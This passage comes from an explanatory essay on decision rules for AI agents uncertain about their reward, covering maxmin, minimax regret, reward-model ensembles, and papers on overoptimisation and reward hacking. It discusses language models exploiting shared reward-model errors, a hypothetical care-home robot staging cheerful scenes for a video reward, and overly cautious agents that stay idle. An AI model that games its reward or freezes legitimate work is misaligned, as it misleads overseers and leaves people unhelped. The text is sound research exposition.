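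Dividing by the range also makes the result depend on policies the robot would never choose. In the example with Ada and Ben, each candidate runs from 0 to 10, so dividing by the range changes nothing. But suppose the robot could also leave the medicine cupboard unlocked, which Ada's candidate scores at −90 and Ben's at 0. The range of Ada's candidate rises to 100, so after normalisation an hour with Ada is worth 0.01 and an hour with Ben 0.1. The robot would still never leave the cupboard unlocked, but it would now spend about 9.1 hours with Ada instead of 5.

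### Minimax regret

Minimax regret removes offsets in another way. It uses the best policy under each candidate as that candidate's zero point, so it doesn't need a baseline:

$$\text{Regret}_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_i(\pi') - V_i(\pi)$$

Adding a constant to a candidate reward doesn't change its regrets, because both terms in the regret rise by the same amount. But if we multiply the reward by ten, its regrets become ten times as large.

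| Policy | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Regret under R3 | Largest | Largest with R3 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| Tidy | 5 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Help | 0 | 7 | 4.5 | 7 | 45 |
| Stage | 9 | 0 | 6.5 | 9 | 65 |

Without randomising, the rule picked Help in the original example because Help falls only 4.5 short of the best policy under R3, while Tidy falls 11 short under R2. Unlike the maxmin rule for gains, this rule takes account of what an agent loses by being cautious. But the result depends on the size of R3. Once R3 is more than about 2.4 times as large as in the original example, Tidy has the smallest maximum regret. If R3 is ten times as large, the maximum regret is 11 for Tidy and 45 for Help.

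Allowing lotteries makes minimax regret look worse in this example. In the original units, the best lottery picks Help about 41% of the time, Stage 43% and Tidy 16%, and its regret is about 4.64 under all three candidates. The robot would stage cheerful scenes slightly more often than it helped anyone, because staging reduces its regret under R2. The maxmin rule for gains never stages scenes here.

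Dividing the regrets by the ranges removes the dependence on units and gives the proportional regret that Turner used. Help's largest proportional regret is 0.69, under R3, compared with 0.92 for Tidy and 1 for each of the others. So normalising leads a robot that uses minimax regret without randomising to choose Help, but a robot that uses maxmin still doesn't. This works for minimax regret only because R3 is an imperfect inverse of R1. If an exact inverse replaces R3, Help has a proportional regret of 1 under it, and the robot chooses Tidy.

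### When the candidates have no size limit

An engineer can inspect the scales of three candidates, but many methods for learning rewards produce infinite sets, and some of these contain every positive multiple of every candidate. With such a set, the baseline is always a best choice under the maxmin rule, because it scores 0 under every candidate and no policy has a worst case above 0. If a policy loses under any candidate, its worst-case loss is unlimited, since the set includes arbitrarily large multiples of that candidate. If it gains under all of them, its worst case is 0, since small enough multiples bring its lowest gain arbitrarily close to 0. Useful policies may therefore tie with the baseline, but the rule gives no reason to prefer them to waiting.

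Sets like this occur in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches an expert and tries to work out which reward the expert is maximising. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls the rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour the feasible set. If the expert's behaviour is optimal under one reward, it is also optimal under that reward multiplied by any positive number, so the feasible set can contain arbitrarily large rewards.

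Lazzati and Metelli want to carry the expert's behaviour over to a new environment, where these rewards may recommend different policies. One existing approach applies minimax regret to the feasible set. They point out that every policy's largest regret would be infinite unless the designers restrict the feasible set to a bounded part. The reason is the same as in the care home, where Help's regret under R3 grows from 4.5 to 45 to 4,500 as R3 gets larger.

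The usual restriction requires the reward for each action in each state to lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias this introduces compared with some other bounded set. They add that the minimisation is hard to compute, because finding the worst reward for a policy means maximising a convex function, and that the resulting policy may be too conservative.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer an average. One well-known version gives equal weight to every reward within fixed limits. Some policies are optimal under more of these rewards than others, so this weighting makes some policies likelier before any behaviour is observed, though it seems neutral. They instead construct a bounded set of rewards that gives every policy the same share, and average the rewards in it that fit the expert's behaviour. They call this average the centroid and derive a formula for it.

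An agent that plans with the centroid also minimises its average regret over those rewards. Expected reward is linear in the reward function, so if *R̄* is the average reward,

$$\text{average regret of } \pi = \text{constant} - V_{\bar R}(\pi)$$

where the constant is the average score of the best policy for each reward. No single reward has a veto over an average, though a very large one can still dominate it. With the plausibilities from the care home, Help remains ahead of Tidy until R3 is about 50 times its original size. Minimax regret switched at 2.4 times.

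Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (PAGAR), a method by Weichao Zhou and Wenchao Li for learning from demonstrations, instead keeps the worst case. It trains one policy, the protagonist, to do well under rewards chosen to maximise the gap between its performance and that of a second policy, the antagonist. This gap serves as an estimate of regret. Zhou and Li claim that under certain conditions PAGAR avoids failures caused by inferring the wrong reward, and that it does better than standard imitation methods on complex tasks and when moved to new settings. The rewards have to fit the demonstrations, which should exclude a reward that makes the expert's behaviour the worst possible, but a candidate that reverses only in new situations could still fit.

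### Rewards correlated with a proxy

Another way to limit a set of candidate rewards is to fix the zero point and spread of each one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do this for an agent with one imperfect reward, the proxy, and a reference policy whose behaviour is acceptable. They assume that the true reward has some correlation *r* with the proxy in the situations that the reference policy encounters, and train the agent against the worst reward with that correlation.

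Let μ_π be the share of time that policy π spends on each state-action pair, meaning each combination of a situation and an action taken in it, with later time counting for less. Let μ_ref be the same for the reference policy, and let *P* be the proxy, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under μ_ref. The candidate set contains every reward *R* that satisfies three conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[R] = m, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}(R) = \sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\,P\right] = r$$

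The first condition gives the reference policy the same score *m* under every candidate, so it acts as a baseline. The second gives every candidate the same spread, σ. Because all candidates share *m* and σ, changing these values shifts or stretches every policy's worst-case score in the same way and doesn't change which policy is best. Liu and colleagues set *m* to 0 and σ to 1.

To find the worst case, we can return to the picture of rewards as arrows. With *m* = 0 and σ = 1, each candidate is *r* times the proxy plus √(1 − *r*²) times some component uncorrelated with the proxy. Let *a* be the policy's expected proxy reward. The policy may also differ from the reference in ways that have nothing to do with the proxy, and we can call the size of this difference *b*. An opponent choosing the reward would point the uncorrelated component directly against that difference, so the policy's lowest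 gain is

$$r\,a - \sqrt{1-r^2}\;b, \qquad b = \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - a^2}$$

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time. It is the average, under the reference policy, of the squared relative change in time spent on each state-action pair. Liu and colleagues derive the same objective with Lagrange multipliers. Their general version multiplies the whole expression by σ and then adds *m*.

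Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1. If the correlation *r* is 0.9, the policy is guaranteed to gain at least 0.46. If *r* is 0.3, its lowest gain is −0.65, so the agent would do better to follow the reference policy. At that correlation, a policy can beat the reference in the worst case only if *b* is less than about 31% of *a*.

For any *r* above 0, the set can't contain both a candidate and its exact inverse, because the inverse has correlation −*r* with the proxy. But it can contain near-inverses. If two candidates have the same proxy component and opposite uncorrelated components, their correlation with each other is 2*r*² − 1. When *r* is 0.3, this is −0.82, or an angle of about 145 degrees.

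### Actions the reference policy never takes

All three conditions are averages over what the reference policy does. If that policy never takes a particular action in a particular situation, the pair has no weight in the averages, so the candidate set includes rewards that are arbitrarily low for that pair. If the agent spends one hundred-thousandth of its time on such a pair, a reward of −1 billion there lowers its score by 10,000 without changing the candidate's mean, spread or correlation with the proxy.

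The agent therefore can't guarantee anything if it ever does something new. The paper's main theorem guarantees that the true gain over the reference policy is at least the value of the formula above, but only for policies that stick to state-action pairs the reference policy visits. An agent limited to these policies can only change how often it does things the reference policy already does. If designers used doing nothing as the reference policy, every other action would be new, and the agent would never act.

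Avoiding unvisited pairs is also difficult in practice, because an agent in a complex environment has to estimate how often each policy visits each pair. Liu and colleagues use a neural network to estimate the ratio of the two policies' visit frequencies. They compare their method with Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), an earlier method that maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty based on the same divergence. In a traffic simulation, ORPO's policy spent about 0.04% of its time on pairs that the reference policy never visited. Training the network for longer cut this to about 0.02%, and the max-min policy spent no time on such pairs.

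### What happened in the experiments

The researchers tested their method on five tasks, with five training runs each: controlling traffic, managing a pandemic, controlling blood glucose, watering tomatoes in a small grid world and training a language model. In the tomato task, the proxy gives a bonus for standing at a sprinkler, while the true reward counts only watered tomatoes. In the language-model task, a model with 70 million parameters provides the proxy and one with 8 billion provides the true reward. All scores in this table are relative to the reference policy, which scores 0.

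| Task (correlation *r*) | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (0.3) | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic (0.7) | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (0.9) | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.54 | −1.71 |
| Tomatoes (0.4) | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model (0.4) | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policies have better worst cases than ORPO on every task, by a factor of more than 80,000 in the pandemic simulation, but they earn less true reward on three of the five tasks. The worst-case figures exclude state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, because including them would allow unlimited losses.

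This omission matters for the tomato task. A version of ORPO with the longer-trained network has a worst case of −1.09 there, better than the max-min policy's −1.37, but it spends about three times as long on unvisited pairs. If the lowest possible reward for those pairs were −100,000, the ORPO version's worst case would fall to about −4.2 and the max-min policy's to about −2.4.

Every worst-case score in the table is negative. The reference policy scores 0 under every candidate, so a strict max-min agent would have preferred it to all five max-min policies. The training process evidently didn't find this solution, perhaps because it updates the policy in small steps and relies on estimated visit ratios. In these experiments, all five policies earned more true reward than the reference policy, so an agent that applied the rule exactly would have given up those improvements.

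The results also depended heavily on the assumed correlation, *r*, which Liu and colleagues chose for each task by trying several values and comparing worst-case returns. In the traffic simulation, the max-min policy improved the true reward, in its original units, from the reference policy's −1,004 to −750 at *r* = 0.3 and −733 at *r* = 0.4, but did worse than the reference at all other tested values from 0.1 to 0.8. In the tomato task, it beat the reference at values from 0.2 to 0.6 and did much worse outside that range. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low correlations to excessive caution and those at high correlations to excessive trust in the proxy. They suggest starting with a moderate value if the correlation is unknown.

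Their other remedy is to make the set of candidate rewards smaller. A linear version of the method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. This excludes candidates that reverse the direction of a feature or arbitrarily penalise unfamiliar actions. With this smaller set, the linear policy had a positive worst case of 0.20 in the traffic simulation and 0.65 in the pandemic one, so the agent had a reason to leave the reference policy.

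These guarantees depend on knowing the right features. The traffic simulation's proxy uses vehicle speed while the true reward uses commuting time, and the pandemic simulation's proxy omits political costs. When the researchers tested the linear policies against weighted sums of the true reward's features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

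## What experiments show about sampled candidates and step-by-step minima

In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the agent had a reason to act once the researchers made the set of candidate rewards smaller. Few agents could work with every possible reward. Most have a finite number of candidates, either drawn at random from a larger set or trained one at a time. Under the maxmin rule, the number chosen affects how cautious the agent is, as does the choice between taking one minimum over a whole course of action and taking a new one at each step.

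### Why more candidates mean more vetoes

Adding a candidate never raises the minimum, so a larger sample can only add vetoes. Suppose an agent draws its candidates at random, each with a probability equal to its plausibility. A candidate with 1% plausibility turns up at least once in 63% of samples of 100, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Once in the sample, it counts as much as any other candidate, because the minimum doesn't depend on how often each one appears.

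In the care home, the near-inverted candidate R3 has a plausibility of 0.02. If the robot samples ten candidates, R3 is missing 82% of the time, and the robot will usually help the residents. If it samples 100, R3 is present 87% of the time, and the robot will usually tidy. The robot has the same information about the residents in both cases. As the sample grows, an average gets closer to the plausibility-weighted average over all the candidates, while a minimum gets closer to the score from the worst candidate with any plausibility.

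Ordinary estimation errors have a similar effect, even if no candidate is strange. Suppose each candidate's score for a policy is the policy's true gain plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of five scores is then 1.16 below the true gain on average, and the lowest of 100 is 2.51 below it.

| Number of candidates | Chance of including a 1% candidate | Expected minimum, relative to the true gain | Chance that a policy with a true gain of 2 gets a negative score |
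|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 5% | −1.16 | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | −1.54 | 21% |
| 25 | 22% | −1.97 | 44% |
| 100 | 63% | −2.51 | 90% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | −3.24 | over 99.9% |

The expected minimum falls more and more slowly as the set of candidates grows, but a single negative score is enough to block a policy. A policy whose true gain is two standard deviations above the baseline would pass about nine times in ten with five candidates, and about one time in ten with 100.

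These figures assume independent errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected drop is √(1 − ρ) times as large. At a correlation of 0.9, the drop is 0.37 for five candidates and 0.79 for 100, so taking the minimum over many similar candidates can lower the score less than taking it over a few different ones. The shared part of the error moves every score up or down together, and taking the minimum does not correct it.

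### One minimum for the trajectory or one for each step

A trajectory is the sequence of states that an agent passes through. So far, each candidate has scored the whole of a policy before the agent takes the minimum. The agent could instead take the lowest score at every step and add those up. The result can never be higher:

$$\sum_t \min_i R_i(s_t)\ \le\ \min_i \sum_t R_i(s_t)$$

One candidate reward gives the trajectory its lowest total. At each step, the lowest score across candidates is no higher than that candidate's score, so the sum of these step-by-step minima is no higher than the trajectory's lowest total.

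Two steps are enough to make a difference. Suppose the robot has Ada's and Ben's candidates from the example with three residents. It is considering spending an hour with Ada and an hour with Ben, and waiting would score 0.

| | Hour with Ada | Hour with Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's candidate | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Ben's candidate | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower of the two | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the robot takes one minimum over the whole trajectory, it still visits both residents. If it takes a separate minimum for each hour, the plan to visit both scores −2, so the robot waits. Ben's candidate gives the lowest score in the first hour and Ada's in the second, although both candidates favour the plan overall.

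Taking the minimum at each step gives the same result as taking a single minimum over a larger set, which contains every reward that uses one candidate at some steps and other candidates at the rest. Over ten steps, two candidates produce 1,024 such combinations, and five produce almost ten million. Many switch back and forth between candidates in ways no designer would find plausible.

Step-by-step minima make planning easier. Taking the lowest score in each state gives an ordinary reward function, so the agent can use standard planning methods. A minimum over whole trajectories can't be split into a reward for each state, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it needs a different method based on linear programming.

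### Inverse reward design and Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two minima in 2017 as part of their work on the engineer who forgot about lava. They use the reward function she wrote to calculate how likely each possible true reward is. All the rewards are linear. The vector *w* holds the feature weights of the true reward, and *w̃* gives the weights that the engineer wrote down. She is more likely to write *w̃* if a robot that followed it in the training environment would do well by the true reward:

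$$P(\tilde w \mid w)\ \propto\ \exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

Here *φ̃* is the average total of each feature that such a robot would collect in training, and β measures how good the engineer is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each true reward once the robot has seen *w̃*:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

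*Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward function the engineer could have written. Calculating it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each one. The researchers tried two approximations. One uses a sample of possible reward functions. The other treats the written reward as β expert demonstrations, each with feature totals *φ̃*, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

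With no lava in training, the lava total is 0 whatever reward the engineer writes, so the lava weight affects neither the exponential nor *Z*. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is therefore the same as its prior. If that prior is centred on 0, about half the sampled candidates will reward crossing lava and half will penalise it, so a robot that plans for the worst case will go around the lava.

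The experiments used Lavaland, a grid world with four kinds of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the simplest version, the robot could identify all four kinds of terrain. In a second version, the robot had two sensors that agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to the first sensor and like the target to the second, so a robot that relied on the second sensor would head for the lava.

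In two harder versions, the robot had no direct knowledge of the terrain, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. In one, the engineer fitted a reward function to the raw measurements, using 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognise those three kinds of terrain and attached rewards to its output. Neither method had a category for lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots touched lava in a smaller share of runs when they planned against the worst sampled reward than when they took the written reward literally. Results on raw measurements were similar to those in the simpler versions. Both kinds of robot did worse with the classifier, which could easily mistake at least one lava square for the target.

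In a preliminary comparison, taking the minimum across candidates at each step was substantially more robust than taking it over whole trajectories. The researchers suspect that the stricter step-by-step rule made up for a sample of candidates that was too small to contain the worst case. Step-by-step minima only require that each dangerous kind of terrain is penalised by some candidate in the sample, whereas a whole-trajectory minimum requires a single candidate that penalises all of them. If there are five unfamiliar kinds of terrain, and each candidate has an independent 50% chance of penalising each one, a sample of 20 will almost certainly include a candidate that penalises each kind, but there is only a 47% chance that it includes one that penalises all five.

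The researchers also compared three reference points for setting each candidate's zero: the robot's starting state, the average features from training, and a measure of how much reward all possible trajectories offer under that candidate. The training average worked best. They think this was because the test maps were similar to the training maps, so the robot could usually find a route like those from training. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

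These results cannot reveal paralysis because the experiments counted only contact with lava. A robot that never left its starting square would have had a perfect score. When the starting state is the reference point, a robot will try to stay there if the candidate rewards disagree strongly enough, which the researchers call a desirable property.

The researchers acknowledge that a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold. Neither appeared in training, so the formula treats them the same way, and some of the sampled candidates will penalise gold too. Drawing more candidates would only make this more certain. The researchers expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

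### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models have tested minima on a larger scale. They train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. They can then generate *n* responses to a prompt and return the one with the highest score (best-of-*n*), or use the scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Pushing either method too far leads to overoptimisation, in which the scores keep rising while the responses get worse, because both methods favour responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

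One defence is to train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and use the lowest score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and gave response *a* to prompt *q* the score

$$R_{\min}(q,a) = \min_i R_i(q,a)$$

This resembles the step-by-step minimum, because the lowest score for each response can come from a different reward model. Under the maxmin rule for whole policies, the agent would average each reward model's scores over all the prompts and then take the lowest average.

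A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, both in labelling the training data and in measuring the results. The main experiments used ensembles of models with 44 million parameters. In some experiments, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate how often people disagree.

In best-of-*n* tests with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, maximising the ensemble's average score eventually led to overoptimisation, but maximising the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, didn't. The three rules still produced responses of similar quality. With noisy labels, the minimum's choices beat a single reward model's 58.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the average and 58.2% for the penalised average.

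In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Eliminating it also required a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Coste and colleagues warn that taking the minimum can also reduce performance because it is so conservative.

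Coste and colleagues also varied the number of reward models. Going from three to four made a noticeable difference, while four and five gave similar results in most cases. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites this work for the claim that four or five members brought no gain, and uses three. That claim is hard to reconcile with the difference that Coste and colleagues report between three and four. Neither paper tests sets of close to 100 models, where the earlier figures suggest that vetoes would be common.

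Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from people rather than from a larger model. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They also adjusted the training to keep the reward models' zero points comparable, because preference data determine only the difference between two scores.

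The reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the preference data did not determine a single reward, and when two of these models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they agreed only 26% of the time if they were pretrained separately and 43% if they shared pretraining.

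The next table gives the share of prompts on which the chosen response beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model. The ensembles have five separately pretrained members. The system chose from 64 responses for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and reward-model size | Single reward model | Average of five | Minimum of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
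| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

The minimum did better than a single reward model in every row, but worse than the average in five of the six. Eisenstein and colleagues judged it inferior overall to the alternatives. Its strictness may explain some of that gap, but the gap was at most 2.4 percentage points, much smaller than paralysis would produce. Best-of-*n* can't show strict inaction anyway, because the system has to return one of its responses.

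### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

More recently, researchers have mostly looked for ways to be cautious without taking a plain minimum over many reward models. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores for a single answer about who created Superman varied widely. The researchers use the average score but penalise the language model more for changing its behaviour where the scores vary most.

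The method's illustrative example is a choice between three options, the worst of which has a very uncertain estimated reward. A policy that ignored the uncertainty had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random. Taking the uncertainty into account cut that chance to 0.15%. In tests on three language models, the method gave more consistent results across 80 training runs, though this may be partly because it changed the models less. The method's guarantee requires that the estimated rewards are centred on the true ones and that the errors for different responses are independent, so it doesn't cover a systematic error in favour of, say, long answers.

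*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) also takes the minimum, but over language models instead of reward models. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one language model on each. It then gives each response a weight equal to the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, apart from a correction for each prompt.

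As in the care home, one model can block an answer, here by giving it a probability of zero. Suppose one model gives three possible answers probabilities of 80%, 20% and 0%, and another gives them 0%, 20% and 80%. The lowest probabilities are 0%, 20% and 0%, so the system always gives the middle answer, even though each model gives a different answer 80%. To find it, the system draws answers from one model and rejects those to which the other gives a low probability. This would take five draws on average in this example, and more if the models agreed less. The researchers suggest that the system could answer "I don't know" after a set number of draws without an acceptable answer.

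Barla and colleagues prove that the best number of models is the smallest that makes the estimates reliably cautious. In their experiments, two were enough to prevent overoptimisation with 7-billion-parameter models, and three were enough with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their theorem requires many more, with 43 models needed for 95% confidence on only 100 prompts with ten possible responses each.

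Using more models than necessary made the results worse for both 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Mistral. The researchers attribute this to each model receiving a smaller share of the data, so it isn't clear evidence that the extra vetoes caused the decline. At the best point in training, PEPO's responses beat the original model's 76.1% of the time for Llama and 87.2% for Mistral. The stronger of two rival methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

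PEPO also has a faster version that works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On Llama, after one pass through the training data, the version that combines the models over whole responses had a higher win rate than the token-by-token version. This could be due to a stricter minimum or to the approximation that the faster version relies on.

### Errors that every member shares

Taking the minimum helps when at least one member of the ensemble gives a bad response a low score. According to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a language model trained to maximise an ensemble's average score quickly finds responses that exploit errors in some members but not all. Coste and colleagues saw signs of this too. With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when they maximised the average, but by only about 20% when they penalised disagreement.

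If every member of the ensemble makes the same mistake, the lowest score will reflect it too. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such shared mistakes after reinforcement learning. About 8% of the answers in their dialogue data were in list format, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the language model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. They used the average score in these tests, but the language models developed similar habits when trained on each member alone, so the lowest score would probably have favoured the same habits.

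The experiments suggest that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, where the training data give some guidance, but can all make the same mistake on responses unlike anything in the data. Reinforcement learning moves the language model towards such responses.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that disagreement between members of any set of automated judges can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every judge gives long answers an extra point. The scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better and the judges made no mistake. No rule that uses only the scores, including the minimum, can tell these cases apart. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence about quality.

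In one of their tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. If all the judges' errors were equally large, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, the expected minimum of five scores is 0.77 standard deviations below the average, instead of 1.16 for independent scores. The judges may be less alike than this suggests, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes would look like errors that all four shared.

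They also compared ways of combining five judges on 120 maths problems, with 32 answers to each from a small language model. Only 44 problems had a correct answer among the 32. The minimum picked a correct answer for 13 of them, the average for 12 and the best single judge for 9. The difference between 13 and 12 is far too small to matter, and each rule missed the correct answer on most of the 44 problems.

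In these language-model experiments, shared errors did more damage than an over-strict minimum. But the experiments were unlikely to produce a serious veto, because the ensembles were small and their members had learned from similar or identical data. The reward models that Coste and colleagues trained agreed with held-out labels 60–75% of the time, whereas a near-inverted candidate would have agreed well below 50% of the time. A candidate that reversed only in new situations could still have agreed with those labels, but nobody deliberately included one.

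Making the members more different is the obvious way to reduce shared errors, but it also lowers the minimum. The results from Eisenstein and colleagues contain a hint of this trade-off. At the two larger model sizes, using the minimum instead of the average lowered results by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points when members were pretrained separately, and by 0.1 to 1.7 points when they shared pretraining. The drop was larger with separate pretraining for both tasks at both of these sizes, although the smallest dialogue models showed the reverse. Separate pretraining was still worthwhile because it improved results under either rule.

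## Pruning candidates by likelihood and posterior probability

In those ensembles, every reward model counted equally, however well it fitted the data. Designers who can estimate how plausible each candidate is can instead prune the set by removing the least plausible ones before taking the minimum. In the care home, this is enough to make the robot help again. But an inverted candidate may predict everything seen so far perfectly well, in which case the evidence gives no reason to remove it.

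### A minimum with no threshold

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, design an agent that finishes its own task and then leaves the world to others. The agent doesn't know what those others will want, so it has a set of value functions, each with a probability. A value function *V* gives the total reward that someone can expect from a given state onwards. In one version, the agent's reward for finishing in state *s*′ includes the probability-weighted average of these values. In another, it includes the lowest:

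$$\min_{V:\ P(V)>0} V(s')$$

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest using the minimum to avoid rare disasters. Under the minimum, a value function with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as one with a probability of 0.6.

More evidence hardly ever changes the choice under such a rule. Bayesian updating reduces a candidate's plausibility to zero only if something happens that had zero probability under that candidate. Suppose each new observation in the care home is twice as likely under R1, the intended reward, as under R3, the near-inverse. After 100 observations, R3 is less than 10⁻³⁰ times as plausible as R1, but it still stops the robot from helping.

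Pruning would fix this only when the candidates are rival guesses about the same thing. In *Be Considerate*, the value functions can also belong to different people. A low probability might then mean that someone rarely uses the room, which is no reason to ignore them.

### Likelihood-ratio cut-offs

The likelihood *L*ᵢ of a candidate is the probability it gives to the data observed so far. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, keep a theory only if its likelihood is at least a fixed fraction *c* of the best theory's:

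$$L_i \ \ge\ c\,\max_j L_j, \qquad 0 < c \le 1$$

The rule keeps only the best-fitting theories at *c* = 1 and almost all theories as *c* approaches 0. If each theory is a single value of an unknown quantity, the rule matches a standard statistical test for large samples. A cut-off of *c* = 0.1 discards roughly the values that this test would reject at the 3% significance level.

R3 has a plausibility of 0.02 and R1 has 0.60, a ratio of 1/30. If all three candidates started with equal prior probabilities, the likelihoods of R3 and R1 have the same ratio, so a cut-off of one tenth removes R3. R2, the video reward, has 0.63 times the plausibility of R1 and stays. The robot therefore helps the residents, as it did before R3 was added to the set.

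A few observations can be enough to prune R3. If R1 and R3 start with equal weights and each observation is twice as likely under R1, the ratio of R3's posterior probability to R1's falls to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and then 1/16, so R3 drops out after four observations.

Epstein and Schneider repeat the test on the full set after every observation, so a discarded theory can return. If the fifth observation were twice as likely under R3, the ratio would rise to 1/8 and the robot would go back to tidying. In one of their examples, an agent draws balls from a series of urns, each holding five balls. One ball is the same in every urn, and an administrator replaces the other four before each draw. The agent tries to learn the colour of the fixed ball. After a run of mostly black draws, the agent's range of probabilities that this ball is black is narrow, but a single white draw widens it again.

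Suppose 60% of the draws from the urns are black. The fixed ball might be black, with half of the other four black on average, or white, with three of the other four black every time. Without a cut-off (*c* = 0), the agent never rules out either colour. With any positive cut-off, it eventually settles on black, and the size of the cut-off only affects how long this takes. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* describes a related test under which the agent's uncertainty can persist even with a single unchanging urn.

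Comparing every theory with the best-fitting one can remove the intended reward if the best fit is contrived. Suppose the intended reward, R1, gives each observation a probability of 0.8, and someone adds a candidate tailored afterwards to give every observation a probability of 1. After 11 observations, R1's likelihood is 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09 times that of the tailored candidate, so a cut-off of one tenth removes R1. Epstein and Schneider decide in advance which theories to allow, which limits such tailoring. Comparing plausibilities instead of likelihoods would also help, if the contrived candidate has a low prior.

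### Reliability and the β-mass set

An older proposal, from Gärdenfors and Sahlin's *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1982), considers the quality of the evidence as well as the fit. The philosopher Paul Weirich sets out its steps in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*. A decision maker lists every probability assignment that their information does not rule out, then ranks the assignments by how much good evidence supports them. They discard those below a minimum level of reliability and apply the maxmin rule to the rest.

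Gärdenfors and Sahlin don't define reliability precisely, but suggest thinking of it as how likely an assignment is to be the correct one. Reliability could distinguish two candidate rewards that fit their data equally well. A candidate learnt from careful interviews with every resident would be more reliable than one learnt from a few overheard remarks.

The threshold depends on how much epistemic risk the decision maker will accept, meaning the risk of discarding the correct assignment. If they accept enough, a single assignment remains and they maximise ordinary expected utility. If they have no relevant information, the rule reduces to choosing the option with the best worst outcome.

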